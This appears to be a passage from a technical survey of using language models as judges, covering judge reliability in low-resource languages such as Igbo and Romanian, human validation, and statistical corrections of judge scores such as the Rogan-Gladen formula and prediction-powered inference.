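Choosing a judge from a different company than the candidate doesn't prevent preference leakage, because the candidate may have been trained on the judge's output. Developers rarely disclose their training data in enough detail to rule this out. Models from different families also train on much of the same text and may assign high probability to the same answers. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o with Llama as the judge would hardly have changed the result of the comparison between the two student models.

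A judge from another family can also be worse at grading. In the first table, GPT-4's win rate was only 2.3 points higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when humans voted, and a weaker outside judge could easily introduce larger errors. The outside judge also still needs a correct reference answer for questions it can't answer itself.

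## Judging in low-resource languages

Most of the evidence on judges comes from English, the language models have been trained on by far the most. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) compare how much text two widely used training collections contain in ten African languages. One collection has 1.8 billion documents in English but fewer than 180,000 (less than 0.01% of that number) in some of the African languages. Researchers call such languages low-resource because they have little text or labelled data for training models.

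A judge can fail in these languages for at least three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. An Igbo proverb, for example, teaches that a family shares its resources first by extended family and then by nuclear family. Suppose a model explains in fluent Igbo that the proverb calls for equal portions for every individual. That is wrong, but a judge might still pass it:

| Cause | Why the judge passes the answer | How to test for it |
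|---|---|---|
| Poor reading | It misunderstands the Igbo sentence | Grade the same answer in Igbo and in English |
| Missing cultural knowledge | It understands the sentence but doesn't know the custom | Grade answers about Igbo customs that are written in English |
| A different standard | It knows the custom but gives credit for a sensible-sounding answer | Ask people why they disagree with the judge |

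Few studies separate these causes cleanly, and many report a single agreement figure that could reflect any of them.

### The same answer in several languages

A judge that reads two languages equally well should give the same verdict on an answer and on a faithful translation of it. Fu and Liu (2025) tested this in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* with five judges, all from 2024 or earlier, and 25 languages. They took items from five datasets that contain the same material in several languages, covering questions about a text, maths problems, translations, summaries and dialogues. The judges decided whether each answer was correct and separately graded it from 1 to 5.

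To measure consistency, Fu and Liu treated each language as a rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters. If $m$ raters label item $i$, and $n_{ij}$ of them choose label $j$, the share of rater pairs that agree on the item is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij} - 1)$$

With $\bar{P}$ as the average of $P_i$ over all items and $p_j$ as the overall share of label $j$, Fleiss' kappa is

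$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}, \qquad \bar{P}_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

The abstract gives an average of about 0.3, which later papers often repeat, but the averages across the 25 combinations of judge and dataset are lower, at 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, averaging 0.34 on yes-or-no verdicts.

These values are low partly because of the test. Fu and Liu needed answers that matched exactly across languages, so they graded only the datasets' own reference answers, which are supposed to be correct. A good judge should accept nearly all of them, but kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. Suppose a judge grades the same 100 correct answers in four languages, accepting 90 in all four and the other ten in only three. It is right 97.5% of the time, but its kappa is about −0.03. A judge that accepts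 the same 60 answers in every language and wrongly rejects the other 40 has a kappa of 1.

The real results contain similar cases. On questions about a text, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers and had a kappa of only 0.14. On summaries, GPT-4o accepted 65.6% and had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54. Under the kappa formula, these figures imply that GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in two languages about 96% of the time and GPT-4o only about 79% of the time, so GPT-3.5 was more consistent despite its much lower kappa.

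A low kappa means that when a judge rejects an answer in one language, it is hardly more likely to reject the same answer in another. Its rejections therefore depend mostly on something other than the answer's content, such as chance or how well the judge reads each language.

Comparisons between English and one other language suggest that the problem lies in how judges read the other language. On questions about a text, agreement between verdicts in English and in Spanish or German, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On maths problems, Llama 3.3's verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of 0.002, which is almost no agreement beyond chance. Llama accepted only 64% of the correct maths answers overall, so the low kappa can't easily be explained by one verdict being far more common than the other. But the study included only correct answers, so it can't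 show whether judges miss more errors in Telugu than in English.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, used answers of more varied quality. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 questions that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. Google Translate then turned the questions and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six judges answered yes-or-no questions about each version, including whether the response was safe and whether it took account of cultural cues in the question. The table gives the share of matching verdicts across the six languages and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

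| Judge | Safe: matching verdicts | Safe: alpha | Culturally sensitive: matching verdicts | Culturally sensitive: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | 96.3% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 | 96.2% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | 88.6% | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 | 95.7% | 0.20 |
| Command A | 98.7% | 0.09 | 86.9% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | – | 100% | – |

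Alpha is undefined for GPT-4o-mini because it gave every answer in every language the same verdict. Its verdicts were perfectly consistent but uninformative, and it was also grading its own answers. Claude Haiku has the lowest share of matching verdicts on safety but the highest alpha. It called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges mostly accepted it. The judges disagreed about the safety standard even before translation was involved.

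The judges were more consistent on 56 questions about violence, crime and similar topics, where most answers were refusals. Alpha for whether the model had refused was between 0.86 and 0.99. A refusal is easy to recognise in any of these languages, even for a judge that misses finer details in a text. Machine translation may have introduced errors, so some changed verdicts could be correct reactions to a changed answer.

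### Fluent answers about the wrong culture

A judge may read a language well but know little about the people who speak it. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions about the customs of the Igbo, whose language has roughly 30 million speakers, mostly in southern Nigeria. The questions came from community sources, and native speakers checked them. The models answered 59 of them in two to four sentences, once with everything in English, once with only the question in Igbo, and once with both the question and the instructions in Igbo.

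An Igbo linguist scored the answers from 0 to 2 on four criteria. Linguistic quality covers grammar and fluency. Epistemic fidelity means that the answer is accurate and specific to Igbo culture. Representational richness is the depth of cultural detail, and pragmatic proficiency is whether the answer suits the situation. Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored 1,238 answers from the other seven models on the same criteria:

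| Criterion | Weighted kappa | Exact match | Linguist's mean | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic quality | 0.83 | 90.9% | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Pragmatic proficiency | 0.26 | 22.1% | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| Epistemic fidelity | 0.11 | 59.8% | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Representational richness | 0.10 | 59.9% | 0.05 | 0.51 |

The judge, Gemini, gave answers about ten times as much credit for cultural accuracy as the linguist did. The linguist's mean score was 0.05, so at least 94% of the linguist's scores must have been zeros. A label this dominant lowers kappa here too, but Gemini's raw agreement was also low. It matched the linguist on 59.8% of answers, while a program that gave every answer a zero would have matched on at least 94%.

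The judge probably didn't know the material. Gemini picked the right option 97.2% of the time in a multiple-choice version of the same 59 questions, but the linguist rated only 26.0% of its written explanations fully correct. As with the maths and finance questions that Krumdick and colleagues used, a judge that can't answer a question has little basis for grading other models' answers to it.

The four-row table contains less independent evidence than it appears to. The linguist gave each answer the same score for richness as for fidelity, so the two lowest kappas are one finding. Uzor and colleagues reasonably argue that rich detail built on a false premise has no value, but scoring richness this way adds nothing to the fidelity score.

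The 0.83 for linguistic quality may also overstate the judge's ability. Two small Llama models produced broken text when working in Igbo, often repeating the same words. Any judge can tell such text from a fluent paragraph, but Gemini might still miss an unnatural phrase in an otherwise good answer. The broken text may explain why pragmatic proficiency has a rank correlation of 0.88 despite its poor kappa, since both the linguist and the judge scored it low. With only one human rater, nobody can tell how much of the gap between their scores comes from a lenient judge and how much from a strict linguist.

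*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating cultural knowledge, because its judge models never had to read an African language. Models wrote 199 short illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes in five African communities. The stories about Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa characters were in English, and those about Xichangana characters, from Mozambique, were in Portuguese. Nineteen members of these communities rated from 0 to 100 how well the stories fitted their own lives, and five recent judge models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, used the same scale.

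For Luo stories, the judges' scores correlated strongly with the community's, at 0.82 to 0.89. For Hausa stories, the correlations were 0.67 to 0.80. For AmaXhosa stories, no judge's correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For Xichangana stories, the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points too high.

So the same judge, with the same prompt, can be reliable for one community and nearly useless for another. The AmaXhosa result is somewhat uncertain because each community had only about 40 stories, and with so few, a moderate correlation can fail the test. But the small sample alone can't explain a gap of 35 points or more. The judges saw no examples of how a community rates stories. A few examples might reduce such a gap, though the study didn't try this.

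### What counts as acceptable

AI safety institutes and other government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly ran the largest comparison of human and model judgments of safety across languages. In the test, described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, responded to prompts in ten languages about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules). A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its verdicts.

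The judge and the people disagreed most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of responses. The rate was 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay it was 5% or less.

These rates don't follow the amount of text available in each language. Japanese has plenty of text and the highest rate, while Kiswahili has far less text and one of the lowest. But the languages didn't all get the same test. The Cantonese prompts covered only privacy and intellectual property, leaving out jailbreaking, which caused the most disagreements in every non-English language tested on it. Most languages also had few annotators and only one run.

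Even the smaller percentages are hard to interpret without the share of acceptable responses. People accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's, so a judge that accepted everything would disagree with people on about 21% of responses. The actual judge did not do much better than that in Japanese.

The judge and human annotators disagreed most often when a response opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The judge would pass it because of the warning. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The response explained the practical requirements and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted this as factual and properly caveated, while the human annotator found that the detail encouraged the user to go ahead. The mistake had little to do with language. The judge also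 made it in English, where most of its disagreements with people were about privacy. A better translation wouldn't fix it, but a line in the rubric might, such as "A warning does not make harmful instructions acceptable."

The jailbreaking results may partly reflect the design of the test. The testers put the developer's instructions and the user's attack into a single prompt, which makes it less clear which instruction the model should have followed. Vij and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. A judge's disagreement with the annotators therefore doesn't necessarily mean it understood the language poorly.

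The right verdict sometimes depends on where the user lives, because the same response can be a violation in one country and harmless in another. The annotators for Cantonese worked from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016. The Canadian team reports that the judge often ignored regional context and accepted responses that encouraged bad behaviour as long as they contained no detailed steps. A developer can't rely on the judge to infer the jurisdiction, so the prompt has to name it.

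### Too generous or too strict

Researchers often warn that judges are too generous in low-resource languages. Fu and Liu cite early evidence from Hada and colleagues (2024), who found that judges gave higher scores than human annotators in multilingual settings. Those judges are long out of date, but the 2026 results for Igbo and Xichangana also suggest that judges score too generously.

Belay and colleagues found the opposite: native speakers gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 on most criteria. The study built tutors that teach ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu, to English speakers, and both the model and the native speakers graded 100 sampled tutoring texts per language. The gap was especially clear on teaching quality and on linguistic and cultural accuracy, and smaller on coherence and naturalness. The tutoring is mostly in English, so the judge had less African-language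 text to read than in the Igbo study, but it still had to assess whether the explanations of words and customs were right.

Whether a judge seems to score too high or too low probably depends on which texts a study uses. In the Igbo study, the linguist gave nearly every answer a zero for cultural accuracy, so the judge could only score those answers too high. In Belay and colleagues' sample, the native speakers mostly approved of the texts, which left more room for a judge to score too low. Fu and Liu graded only correct answers, so every error was a wrongful rejection. An uncertain judge that gives everything middling scores would look generous in the first study and harsh in the other two.

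Corrections to a judge's scores have to come from human labels on the same kind of text in the same language. Subtracting a fixed number of points on the assumption that judges overrate low-resource languages would have made the tutoring scores less accurate.

### Translating the prompt or the answer

Developers who write their judge prompts in English can handle other languages by translating the prompt into the language of the answer or the answer into English. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested both among nine prompting strategies. They used four open judges and collected more than a million scores from 1 to 5 across 27 languages, 18 of which were low-resource African languages.

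The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the choice of strategy for only 1.2%. Combinations of the two accounted for another 5.6%, because a strategy that raised one judge's scores could lower another's. Translating the prompt raised the mean score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points, but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 and those of the two Qwen 2.5 judges by 0.20 and 0.10. The changes were larger in individual languages, with Aya's mean falling by 2.16 points in Yoruba and 1.56 in Hausa.

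A change in the mean score doesn't show whether the judge improved. Gemma's rise looks like an improvement because about two-thirds of the texts were human-written references, which deserve high scores. But the translated prompt may only have avoided a problem with one particular English prompt. With the plain English prompt, Gemma gave the reference answers to questions an average of only 2.29, far below the other judges, and its scores recovered under other strategies too. Native speakers checked the translated prompts in only some of the languages, so if the Yoruba prompt was poor, Aya's scores may have fallen because of bad instructions.

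Human labels settle more. Outside English, the study has them only for machine translations, 12,565 of them, from a dataset called SSA-MTE. The table gives the rank correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings:

| Prompt | Aya 32B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| The judge gets an expert role for the task and language | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
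| Instructions in the language of the answer | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Answer translated into English first | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Translating the prompt helped three of the four judges a little and hurt Aya badly. Both Qwen judges agreed with people slightly better even though their mean scores dropped, so the mean score is a poor guide to agreement. Giving the judges an expert role worked better than the English instructions for all four, but only Aya improved much. In Subasic and colleagues' English experiments, the role description made no consistent difference.

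All four judges did worse when the answer was first translated into English. That isn't surprising for this task, because the quality of a translation depends partly on how naturally it reads in its own language. Translating it into English removes that information and adds new errors. The method might work better on factual questions, where only the content counts, but the study has no human labels to test this. Translation also can't supply cultural knowledge that a judge lacks. The Luo and AmaXhosa stories were already in English, and the judges were good at grading only one of the two.

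Mehrabi and colleagues also conclude that judges become less stable as resources shrink, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. When they ranked the strategies by the scores each produced for translations, the judges' rankings had an average correlation of 0.46 in high-resource languages, 0.02 in mid-resource languages, 0.39 in the next group down, and 0.04 in low-resource languages, which is not a steady decline. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring language was 0.13 points in the high-resource group and 1.60 in the low-resource group. But the high-resource group has only four languages, and the low-resource group includes a dataset of real machine translations of uneven quality, which should get different scores. Without that dataset, the share of variation that language explains falls from 32.5% to 3.0%.

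Chain-of-thought scoring produced the most even scores across languages. It is unknown whether it makes them more accurate, because the researchers didn't use it for translations, the only non-English texts with human labels. In Fu and Liu's tests, asking GPT-4o to explain its grade raised kappa across languages from 0.25 to 0.32 on questions about a text, but only from 0.11 to 0.13 on translations. Replacing the general rubric with one that defined every grade in detail didn't make the grades more consistent on the questions and hardly changed them on the translations. This is surprising because detailed prompts had made scores more consistent in English.

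### Claims, scores and rankings in Romanian

Few studies compare whole grading methods in a language other than English. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) compares them in Romanian, using public administration documents. Romanian has far more text online than Igbo or Yoruba, so the methods may work less well in languages like those.

Gemini read 100 extracts of three pages each and wrote one question about each extract. It then answered every question twice, once with the extract and once from memory. Two native speakers chose the answer that was more faithful to the extract. Three Gemini judges did the same task in three ways. They split each answer into claims and checked them, as Ragas does for faithfulness, gave each answer a direct score from 0 to 10, or compared the two answers. The figures are the share of pairs on which the judge agreed with the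 native speakers:

| Judge | Language | Claims | Direct scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Romanian | 96% | 86% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Romanian | 87% | 76% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Romanian | 84% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | English | 98% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | English | 98% | 86% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | English | 94% | 90% | 92% |

Judging with claims came first in all six rows, which is more convincing than any single gap. With only 100 pairs, its lead of two or three points in Romanian with Gemini 3 Pro is not meaningful on its own, though its ten-point lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro probably is. Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, was the worse judge of Romanian when using claims, so upgrading the model is a reason to validate the judge again.

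Like the original test of Ragas, the task was easy because the model had to write one answer in each pair from memory. Gemini also wrote all the questions and answers, so the judges were grading text from their own model family, as Creanga and Dinu point out.

Another part of the study produced implausible results. The judges had to tell an original extract from the same extract with an irrelevant page added. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the native speakers on 93% of pairs when it picked out the sentences needed for an answer, but on only 8% when it compared the two extracts and 0% when it scored them separately. Gemini 3 Flash was between 0% and 5% with all three methods. The paper attributes Flash's failure to a lack of reasoning depth, but a judge that guessed would get about half of the comparisons right. Pro's 8% means it picked the wrong extract almost every time, which swapped labels or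 a parsing error could explain. The 0% for separate scores could come from counting ties as errors, since both extracts contain everything the answer needs.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, comparison was the best way to judge whether an answer addresses the question, at 90% against 83% for direct scores. With Gemini 3 Pro, direct scores did better, at 83% against 80% for comparison. Creanga and Dinu recommend comparison for this criterion, but the evidence comes mainly from one model.

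The Romanian test measures claim extraction and claim checking together, so it doesn't show how good the extracted claims were. Extraction has its own difficulties outside English. Romanian often leaves out the subject, so *A publicat romanul în 1818* can mean either "she published the novel in 1818" or "he published" it. If the previous sentence mentions both Mary and Percy Shelley, the extractor could choose the wrong one and turn a true statement into a false claim. Testing extraction alone would require people to compare the claims with the answer in each language, as Metropolitansky and Larson did in English.

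Finding a source to check claims against is also harder. Creanga and Dinu note that methods such as FActScore depend on a knowledge base like Wikipedia, which is often incomplete or outdated in smaller languages. A true claim would then fail the check because no page supports it. Supplying the source document, as in the Romanian test, avoids this problem.

### Multilingual training and juries

The evidence so far does not show the expected benefit from training a multilingual judge on many languages. Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for many languages, had an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.27 on Fu and Liu's yes-or-no verdicts, the same as Qwen 2.5 and lower than GPT-4o. Among the four judges in the study by Mehrabi and colleagues, it also had the lowest correlation with human ratings when the instructions were in English.

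Aya is a general assistant with no special training as a judge, so its results don't settle whether multilingual training for judges works. Pombal and colleagues trained M-Prometheus, a group of open models released in 2025, to judge in many languages. Mehrabi and colleagues point out that the work on M-Prometheus kept the prompt fixed, so it doesn't show whether such judges are less sensitive to prompts.

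Larger models weren't reliably better judges either. Fu and Liu found no consistent improvement from larger versions of Qwen 2.5. In the SSA-MTE results table, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen agreed less with people than the 32-billion-parameter version did under every prompt, although the larger model ran in a compressed form that may have reduced its accuracy.

Fu and Liu's remedy is a majority vote of Llama, Qwen and Aya. The vote was more consistent across languages than the worst of the three in eight of ten tests. But a developer could instead try all three and keep the best, and the vote beat the best single judge in only two of the ten tests. Voting protects against choosing a bad judge when there are no human labels to guide the choice, but it can't help when all three judges lack the same knowledge.

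### How researchers validate these judges

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026) surveys how language researchers use judges outside English. A search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers in the field, found 650 papers that mention language models as judges in the title or abstract. Adding terms such as "low-resource" or "multilingual" reduced this to 49. Of those, 33 actually used a language model to grade text.

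Even the figure of 33 overstates the attention to low-resource languages, because a paper could qualify by covering several large European languages. But the search would have missed a paper on Yoruba that used none of the search terms in its title or abstract. The archive snapshot dates from November 2025, so it includes no studies from 2026.

The survey found that many researchers trust their judges too readily and rely on a single model. Only one of the 33 papers combined the verdicts of several judges. Some researchers were more careful, such as Watts and colleagues (2024), who used both direct scoring and pairwise comparison and checked their judge against human labels. In two papers outside the 33, researchers decided against using a judge, in one case because of low reliability in low-resource languages.

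Human validation is often missing for the languages where it matters most. The survey counts a judge as validated if a paper reports its agreement with people in at least one language. A study of ten languages can meet that condition with human labels in English alone, where annotators are easy to find and the judge is likely to be at its best. The study's scores for a language like Igbo, where annotators are scarce and the judge is likely to be weaker, then come from a judge that nobody has tested in that language.

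## Validating a judge and correcting its scores

How useful human labels are for checking a judge and correcting its scores depends on which answers people label and how.

### Building a human-labelled test set

The labelled answers should cover the same tasks and languages as the answers the judge will grade, and should come from similar systems. A judge that does well in English may fail in Igbo, and one that grades weak models accurately may miss the subtler mistakes of strong ones.

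Random sampling is the simplest way to get a representative set, but it may yield very few bad answers. If 10% of a system's answers are bad, a sample of 200 contains about 20 of them. A judge that rejects 14 of the 20 has an estimated success rate of 70% on bad answers, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Developers can add more bad answers to measure this rate more precisely, but they then can't use the share of bad answers in the set to estimate the system's failure rate.

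*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how closely a judge's scores track people's scores using fewer human labels. Other language models first score every answer. A program then draws 20 random subsets, each the size that the labeling budget allows, and keeps the one in which the judge's correlation with the other models is closest to their correlation on the whole set. People label only that subset. On average, the method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection. Its advantage was smaller in deciding whether a judge clears a fixed threshold, where it beat random selection about 65% of the time. Unlike random sampling, the method doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate, so it doesn't suit the corrections described below.

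### When more than one label is defensible

Suppose people have to call two comments either toxic or not toxic, and 35% choose "toxic" for each. The identical results could hide different opinions:

| What people think | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is defensible | 35% | 35% |
| Both labels are defensible | 0% | 30% |
| Only "not toxic" is defensible | 65% | 35% |

This happens if everyone in the middle group picks "not toxic" when forced to choose. A moderator who wants to remove anything that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should keep the first comment and remove the second, but the labels don't show the difference.

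Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. They found that when raters must pick a single label (forced choice), validation can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one selected when raters may mark every defensible label. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, Mistral Small ranked seventh on toxicity under forced choice, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet in first place, but it ranked first when all defensible labels were counted.

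These rankings depend on an assumption about how often people would also have accepted the other label, because the human data contained only forced choices. The researchers simulated this using a range of rates taken from the judges' own behaviour. The study therefore shows that forced choices can badly mislead a developer, but not how often they do so in practice.

The best remedy is to write instructions that settle the doubtful cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option for comments that people could reasonably label either way. If that isn't possible, raters can mark all the labels they consider defensible. A developer who already has forced-choice labels doesn't have to relabel everything, because in the simulations, collecting both kinds of label for 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

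### Whether a judge can replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a judge is good enough to replace a person. An agreement figure such as Cohen's kappa doesn't settle that question. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it compares how well the judge and the left-out annotator match the remaining annotators. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as annotator $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Both shares include ties. The judge wins against this annotator if the data show, with statistical significance, that

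$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. After a correction for multiple tests, the judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge does at least as well as one annotator on 80, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 85. The judge is slightly worse than the annotator, but it still wins comfortably with an allowance of 0.2, though not with an allowance of 0.1. Developers should therefore choose the allowance before they see the results, and choose a small one if mistakes would be serious.

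On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with at least one prompting technique. The best of many combinations can pass partly by luck, which weakens this evidence. A developer who tries several judges and prompts should therefore confirm the best combination on new labels.

The original test works best when the same people label every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. It often needed only about 100 items.

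### Correcting for known error rates

A judge can pass such a test and still give a system the wrong overall score, because the judge's errors may not cancel out. If the judge only accepts or rejects answers, two rates describe its errors. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good answers that it accepts, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad answers that it rejects.

Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate, meaning the share of answers that people would accept. The judge accepts a share $q_1$ of the good answers and wrongly accepts a share $1-q_0$ of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is

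$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = \theta(q_0+q_1-1) + 1 - q_0$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 82% of a system's answers, the true pass rate is

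$$\theta = \frac{0.82 + 0.70 - 1}{0.95 + 0.70 - 1} = \frac{0.52}{0.65} = 0.80$$

Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are good and 200 are bad. The judge accepts 760 of the good ones and 60 of the bad ones, or 820 in total.

The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The same judge is much further off for weaker systems:

| True pass rate | Pass rate according to the judge |
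|---|---|
| 30% | 49.5% |
| 60% | 69.0% |
| 80% | 82.0% |
| 95% | 91.8% |

The judge also makes systems look more alike than they are. Two systems with true pass rates of 60% and 80% differ by 20 points, but the judge's scores differ by only 13.

### Confidence intervals for corrected scores

The error rates come from a limited number of human labels, so the corrected score inherits their uncertainty. If the judge grades $n$ answers, and people have labelled $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad ones to measure its error rates, the standard error is approximately

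$$\frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

With 1,000 graded answers and 100 labels of each kind, the corrected score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 87%. An interval that ignores the judge's errors would run from 80% to 84%, which is far too narrow. If the judge graded a million more answers, only the first term under the root would shrink, and the margin would still be about six points.

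In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true pass rate, except at a few values where the errors canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended. Lee and colleagues suggest that about 200 labels can bring the interval's width below 0.1, but their example is a special case because the judge passes 30% of the answers and has a specificity of 0.70, so the corrected score is zero and the formula cuts off the lower half of the interval.

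Correcting a judge's score can give a less precise result than ignoring the judge and using the human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can give a more precise result for the same number of labels. None of seven judges was accurate enough on votes from Chatbot Arena, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

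### When error rates differ between systems

The correction tempts developers to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every system. This works only if the judge makes the same errors on all of them. Suppose system B writes more convincing wrong answers than system A, so the judge rejects 70% of A's bad answers but only 50% of B's. Its sensitivity is 0.95 for both:

| | System A | System B |
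|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Pass rate according to the judge | 75.5% | 79.3% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 70.0% | 75.8% |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 70.0% | 65.0% |

B is five points worse than A, but the judge scores it nearly four points higher. Correcting both scores with A's error rates increases B's false lead to almost six points, because the formula divides the gap between the scores by $q_0+q_1-1$, which is 0.65 here.

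This divisor, called Youden's J, is the judge's acceptance rate for good answers minus its acceptance rate for bad ones. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that accepts good and bad answers equally often has a J of 0. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured it for two judges that graded answers from two models to questions in the benchmark MMLU-Pro:

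| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3 12B's answers | J for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

In biology, Mistral Large accepted Gemma's correct answers only nine percentage points more often than its wrong ones. In the weaker of the judges' two subjects, a comparison using shared error rates gave a confidently negative difference, although the true difference was positive.

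Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, the difference between them, and a confidence interval for that difference. To compute confidence intervals, Fiedler resamples the labelled answers and the test questions separately many times and recalculates the result each time. When two systems answer the same questions, their answers stay paired. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because a small sample can hide a large difference. If J is low for every system, the developer needs a better judge, since switching to another formula won't help much.

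*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimation itself. One version lets these rates vary between groups of answers. According to the paper, most evaluation pipelines still treat the judge's verdicts as correct or apply rough fixes.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids error rates altogether. People label a random sample of the system's answers, and the developer measures how far the judge's average differs from theirs on that sample. This difference then corrects the judge's average on the much larger set without labels:

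$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), $s$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of unlabelled answers and $n$ is the number of labelled ones. If the judge passes 82% of 10,000 unlabelled answers, and passes 162 of 200 labelled answers while people pass 158, the correction is −2 percentage points and the corrected pass rate is 80%.

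A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$, chosen to make the result as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts are nearly useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. The margins below are for the same judge as before, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and as many verdicts from the judge as anyone could want:

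| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±5.5 |
| Correction with error rates | ±6.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.4 |
| PPI++ | ±4.1 |

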